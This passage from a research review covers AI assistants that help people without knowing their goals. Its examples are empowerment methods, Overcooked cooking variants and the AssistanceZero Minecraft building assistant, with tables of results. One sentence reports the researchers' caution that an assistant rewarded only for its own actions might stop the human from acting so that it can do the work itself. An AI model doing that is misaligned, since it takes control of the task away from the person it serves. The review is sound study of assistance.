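An assistant could also, in principle, help without working out what the human wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that instead tries to increase the human's empowerment, which means how much her actions affect what happens next. In an illustrative example from the paper, an assistant moves an obstacle out of a person's way. She can now reach more places, and the assistant doesn't need to know where she wants to go.

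The measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing her current action helps to predict a later state of the world. Suppose she is equally likely to turn left or right. Her choice carries one bit of information about where she will end up if each turn leads to a different room, and none if a blocked corridor sends her to the same room either way. The assistant learns to predict the future both with and without her action, and it gets a reward when including her action improves the prediction. It looks ahead, so it can also act now to give her more influence later.

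The paper connects this to what the human actually wants with a theorem. If the assistant plans far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × her average reward

where β again measures how reliably she chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. Raising her empowerment therefore raises the minimum that she can expect to earn. However, the average covers all the goals she might have, and the theorem assumes that these are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. In a kitchen, this would make an onion left on a particular counter as likely a goal as a finished soup.

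The researchers tested the method in Overcooked-AI. A model trained to imitate humans played one cook, and the assistant played the other with no reward for soup. They compared this assistant with one that inferred a reward from behaviour, one that used an older empowerment method and one that moved at random.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random |
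|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The tests used a human model, and no people took part. The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the random assistant came second in two of them, so the human model was probably doing most of the cooking. Each soup earns 20 points, so a score of 8.4 is less than one delivery. One particular reward inference method did badly, but this doesn't show that inferring a goal is a bad idea.

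In one Coordination Ring game, the assistant waits for the human model to put an onion in an empty pot, then adds another to the same pot, although a different pot is nearly full. An agent trained to deliver soup would have reason to fill the nearly full pot first. This assistant empowers the human by letting them choose the pot, even though the soup is finished later.

This experiment hides the reward from the assistant but does not vary the goal. The human model always makes onion soup, so Θ still has one member and the game fails the first condition for a test of assistance. The assistant is also trained on an objective other than the human's reward. The paper acknowledges that the two can conflict, since people often choose things that reduce their options, and gives the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. Similarly, a cook who wants a particular soup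 has to use ingredients that could have gone into another.

With two soups, high empowerment would not guarantee that the human gets the one she wants. Suppose she puts out a bowl when she wants tomato soup and a plate when she wants onion soup, and the assistant fetches the ingredients. Her action completely determines the soup whether the assistant brings tomatoes for the bowl and onions for the plate or does the reverse, so her empowerment is equally high in both cases, but in the second she gets the wrong soup every time. The theorem avoids this by assuming that she knows how the assistant will respond and chooses accordingly, so she would learn to put out the plate for tomato soup. A human model that imitates fixed habits can't make that adjustment, so the assistant would need some evidence of what she wants.

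## Where the views part, and what a hidden goal adds to the difficulty

Most designers of the newer variants agree that an assistant should have to learn some hidden fact about its partner. They disagree about whether that fact must affect the assistant's own score, whether the game or the person should supply it, and how many possibilities there should be.

### Does the hidden goal have to count in the assistant's score?

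An assistant in an assistance game loses points for misreading the goal, while in hidden-utility self-play only the game's own score counts. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* supports the second approach partly with a theorem about people whose way of playing stays fixed. According to the theorem, some mix of private rewards produces practice partners so representative that an assistant trained to do its best with them also scores almost as high as possible with those people. A high score in the game doesn't guarantee that the assistant helps make the soup people want.

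The best evidence for this approach is that volunteers in the Distant Tomato kitchen preferred the resulting agent, but in that kitchen, ignoring a partner who liked tomatoes already lowered the game's score. A better experiment would keep the kitchen and the partners but award 20 points for mixed soups, which scored nothing in the original study. One agent would train on the game's score and another on the partner's private reward. If people found both equally helpful, the agent's reward would not need to include the partner's preference.

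Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the reward an assistant trains on from the score researchers judge it by. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant with no reward for soup, then scores it by how much soup is made. A test of assistance needs to include the hidden goal in its reported score, but whether the training reward must also include it is an empirical question. Laidlaw and colleagues, who rewarded one of their Minecraft assistants only for its own moves, caution that such an assistant might stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

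Some variants leave the hidden fact out of the game's score but measure it elsewhere. *CollabBench* instructs its judge to rate "interaction quality, NOT task completion" and to discount coincidental help, so an assistant could deliver every soup and still get a poor rating. Other variants do not measure the hidden fact at all. In Overcooked-PO, which Yang and colleagues built, each cook sees only part of the kitchen and the partner may be pursuing any of three recipes. The agent learns to predict where an unseen partner is and what she will do next. In the paper's formal model, the partner's preference is part of her strategy and does not affect the shared reward, so it belongs to φ.

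### Assigned goals and held preferences

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers or their program set the goal, so they know which dish was right. A person's own preference is harder to score, because the person may change their mind after seeing what the assistant brings. In 2025, Ghose and colleagues described cooking goals as both easy to name and "inherently emergent", although their simulated human picks one dish and sticks to it.

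Changing preferences also make learning to assist harder in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows the human's goal to change in every round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist if an adversary can choose each new goal in response to earlier rounds. A person who is not an adversary may still change goals in response to what the assistant has just done, and the paper's guarantees do not cover that case.

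Assigned goals still seem good enough for studying inference. In the Minecraft study described below, people built houses they had not chosen, and the assistant learned from their corrections. A direct test in a kitchen would have half the participants choose a soup and write it down in secret, while the other half draw one at random. Everyone would earn money for delivering the soup on their paper. If the same assistants performed best in both groups, researchers could keep assigning soups when they compare how well assistants infer goals. To study changes of mind, they would have to let people change the soup on their paper during the game.

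### Is a handful of soups enough?

An assistant can easily consider every possibility when there are only two soups, but inference can fail even in games this small, as it does with the two block shapes that Lazarski and Fisac analysed.

However, success with a short list may depend on having the list. The robot Ghose and colleagues built in 2025 stopped making mistakes once it had the list of dishes and many examples of how to make them, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the list from that of the examples. Researchers could settle the question by keeping the kitchen and the partner the same and adding recipes until the assistants' ranking changed.

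Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft Building Assistance Game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

The human and the assistant build a house together in a space 11 blocks wide, 10 deep and 10 high. Only the human can see the plan. At each step, a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. There are ten block types, counting air, and more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are usually valid at a time. Both players gain a point when an action brings the structure closer to the plan and lose a point when it takes the structure further away.

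The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants on houses left out of training. An assistant can do some useful jobs with little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it. Other jobs, such as adding the final decorations, require specific information about the plan.

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm that Gessler and colleagues also used to train cooks. PPO can do the building itself. A PPO agent that worked alone and could see the plan finished 79 per cent of the house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for human participants, and all of it in 20 minutes.

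They then trained assistants that could not see the plan. The partner was a model that imitates human builders. The table gives averages over 1,000 games, and an "action" here means placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
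| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The basic PPO assistant did not help. The researchers think it learned early in training that most blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so it stopped building. A right action earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so an action that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above a half. An assistant that cannot yet predict the house therefore loses points by trying to help.

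The best PPO assistant had no memory, received points only for its own actions, and got an extra training signal for placing the right type of block. It saved the human model nine actions.

### How AssistanceZero separates prediction from action

A PPO assistant has to learn what the human wants and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero learns them separately. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, and works as follows:

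1. A neural network with memory reads the history of the game. It estimates which type of block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how many points are still to come.
2. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible sequences of actions in simulation. It draws the human's moves from the network's predictions, and scores each action by its average reward over the houses that the network considers possible.
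3. The assistant favours the actions that the search explored most.
4. After a batch of play, training compares the predicted house with the real plan and the predicted moves with the human's actual moves. It also adjusts the network's suggested actions towards those the search preferred.

The assistant sees the plan only indirectly, through these corrections in training. During a game, it has to rely on what the human does.

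When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained their best PPO assistant to predict the house, its share of the building fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. AssistanceZero does better because it uses its predictions to plan. It needs this planning search only in training, and still built 27.3 per cent of the house without it in the test games. But memory was essential, as a version without it made slightly more wrong changes than right ones.

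The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, pairing each with a more realistic human model that combines imitation with planning. One assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other then learned to copy an expert human assistant. These two assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and cut the human model's actions from 245 to 179.

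### Sixteen builders

In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first build was practice. In the other four, they built it alone, with the assistant trained to copy an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. Participants saw the plan as a transparent outline in the game. The assistants, including the human one, could not see it, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

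Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human assistant. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < .05). Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

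Sixteen people are enough to show that the assistant helps, but the ratings have margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the human benchmark comes from a single player. That player also had to infer the plan and was rated nearly a point higher than the assistant, which suggests that a better assistant could make more use of the same evidence.

### A difficulty of its own

These results support the view that a hidden goal is a separate difficulty. PPO can build a house when it sees the plan, and AssistanceZero's success shows that the human's moves contain enough information to help her. PPO fails to work out the plan from those moves.

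This comparison is imperfect, however, because the PPO agent that could see the plan worked alone, while an assistant's reward also depends on what its partner does. Laidlaw and colleagues give this dependence as one reason PPO does poorly. When they removed this noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, it still built just 3.5 per cent of the house. The hidden plan therefore probably causes most of the difficulty, but confirming this would require training an assistant that can see the plan.

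*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives a mathematical reason to expect such a difficulty. Suppose the human makes one move, the assistant replies with another, and each has six possible moves. If both know the goal, they only have to compare 36 pairs of moves for each goal. If only the human knows it, the assistant has to work out what to do from her move, so they can no longer plan for each goal separately. A joint plan then has to include a move for every goal and a reply to every move. With two goals, there are 6² × 6⁶ such plans, or about 1.7 million, and with ten goals there are nearly three trillion.

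The paper proves that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best pair's reward in the long run. The proof assumes that RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe. But the limit concerns the worst case as games get larger, and a computer can easily check 1.7 million combinations.

For the same reason, the Minecraft results do not show how hard Overcooked would be with a hidden soup. The soup is probably much easier to infer than a house. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 yes-or-no answers, while choosing between two soups takes one. Ordinary self-play agents already manage that choice in OvercookedV2's Demo Cook kitchens, as long as they trained with their partner. But mistakes can do more harm in Overcooked, because a wrong ingredient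 can ruin a whole soup, while a Minecraft player can remove a misplaced block and lose little.

### Three assistants with the same partner

Researchers could measure the difficulty directly in any cooking variant by comparing three assistants: one that they tell the goal, one that has to infer it, and one that ignores it and plans for whichever dish is most likely at the start. The last may still watch its partner to keep out of her way. All three need the same partner, with the same habits. The share of the possible benefit that inference achieves is then

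(score when inferring − score when ignoring) / (score when told − score when ignoring)

In the earlier ten-soup example, this is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 80 per cent. In the original game, knowing the goal makes no difference, so the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined.

The comparison also separates θ from φ, which cross-play scores alone cannot do. If the assistant that knows the dish scores badly, its problem is coordination. If only the assistant that has to infer the dish scores badly, the problem is the hidden goal.

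Lazarski and Fisac point out that no pair of strategies can beat the score of two players who both know the goal, so that score is a ceiling. Their block-building example shows why the partner has to stay the same. Two blocks are already in place, and the human and then the robot each add one more. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose that the human wants the less likely shape a quarter of the time and the robot knows this. If neither makes mistakes, the paper's rewards lead to these averages:

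| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the shape | 2 | 2 |
| Infers it, expecting her to act as if alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Infers it, expecting her to teach | 1.25 | 2 |
| Ignores her goal and assumes the likelier shape | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot that expects the human to act as if she were alone revises its belief about her goal, but never enough to change what it builds, so it scores the same as the robot that ignores her goal. The robot that expects her to teach reaches the ceiling if she does. If she doesn't, it mistakes her ordinary moves for hints and scores worse than if it had ignored her goal. So even in a game with only two goals, inferring the human's goal can lower the score, leave it unchanged, or raise it to the ceiling.

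No paper on an Overcooked variant appears to report all three results for a hidden recipe. Gessler and colleagues report self-play and cross-play scores, but no score for an assistant that can see the recipe. They make the missing test easy to run, because a few lines of text can describe a new kitchen. A designer could put a second recipe indicator next to the uninformed cook and keep the partner's policy frozen.

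Other studies make part of the comparison. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares its assistant with one that infers a reward and one that acts at random, but it uses only one soup. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* proves a bound on how much its agent loses compared with one that knows the task, but the dish is the same in all its Overcooked tasks. In 2026, Ghose and colleagues counted how many more steps their robot took than in an error-free run, which is roughly what a robot that knew the dish could achieve. They did not include a robot that ignores the dish.

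The closest precedent is *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which built a helper for household tasks, such as setting a table, in a simulated home. A neural network suggests possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The helper drops a goal when the person's actions don't match the prediction. It then looks for a step that many of the remaining goals require and that would save the person time. For example, if the remaining goals all require two plates but on different tables, the helper hands the person the plates. The researchers compared this helper with one that was given the person's goal and one that pursued a random goal, which covers all three parts of the test.

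The final table applies the four conditions for a test of assistance to the main variants and, for comparison, to the Minecraft game. A hidden choice counts as a habit if it does not affect which dishes earn points.

| Variant | Goal varies and the assistant can't see it | Partner knows the goal | Assistant's score depends on it | Best action depends on it, and her behaviour is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
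| Original game | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible order lists | No | Yes | Yes | No evidence needed |
| Overcooked-PO | No, only habits | Yes | No | Evidence of habits only |
| NestRL's three salads | No, only habits | Yes | No | Evidence of habits only |
| Hidden-utility self-play | Her private reward does | Yes | No | Only where ignoring her costs points |
| CollabBench | Her personality does | Yes | Only the judge's rating | Yes, for how to treat her |
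| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly through messages |
| OvercookedV2, Demo Cook | Yes | After reading the indicator | Yes | Yes |
| ChefWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandwich or soup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ghose and colleagues' 30 dishes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through mistakes or extra steps | Yes |
| Minecraft building game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
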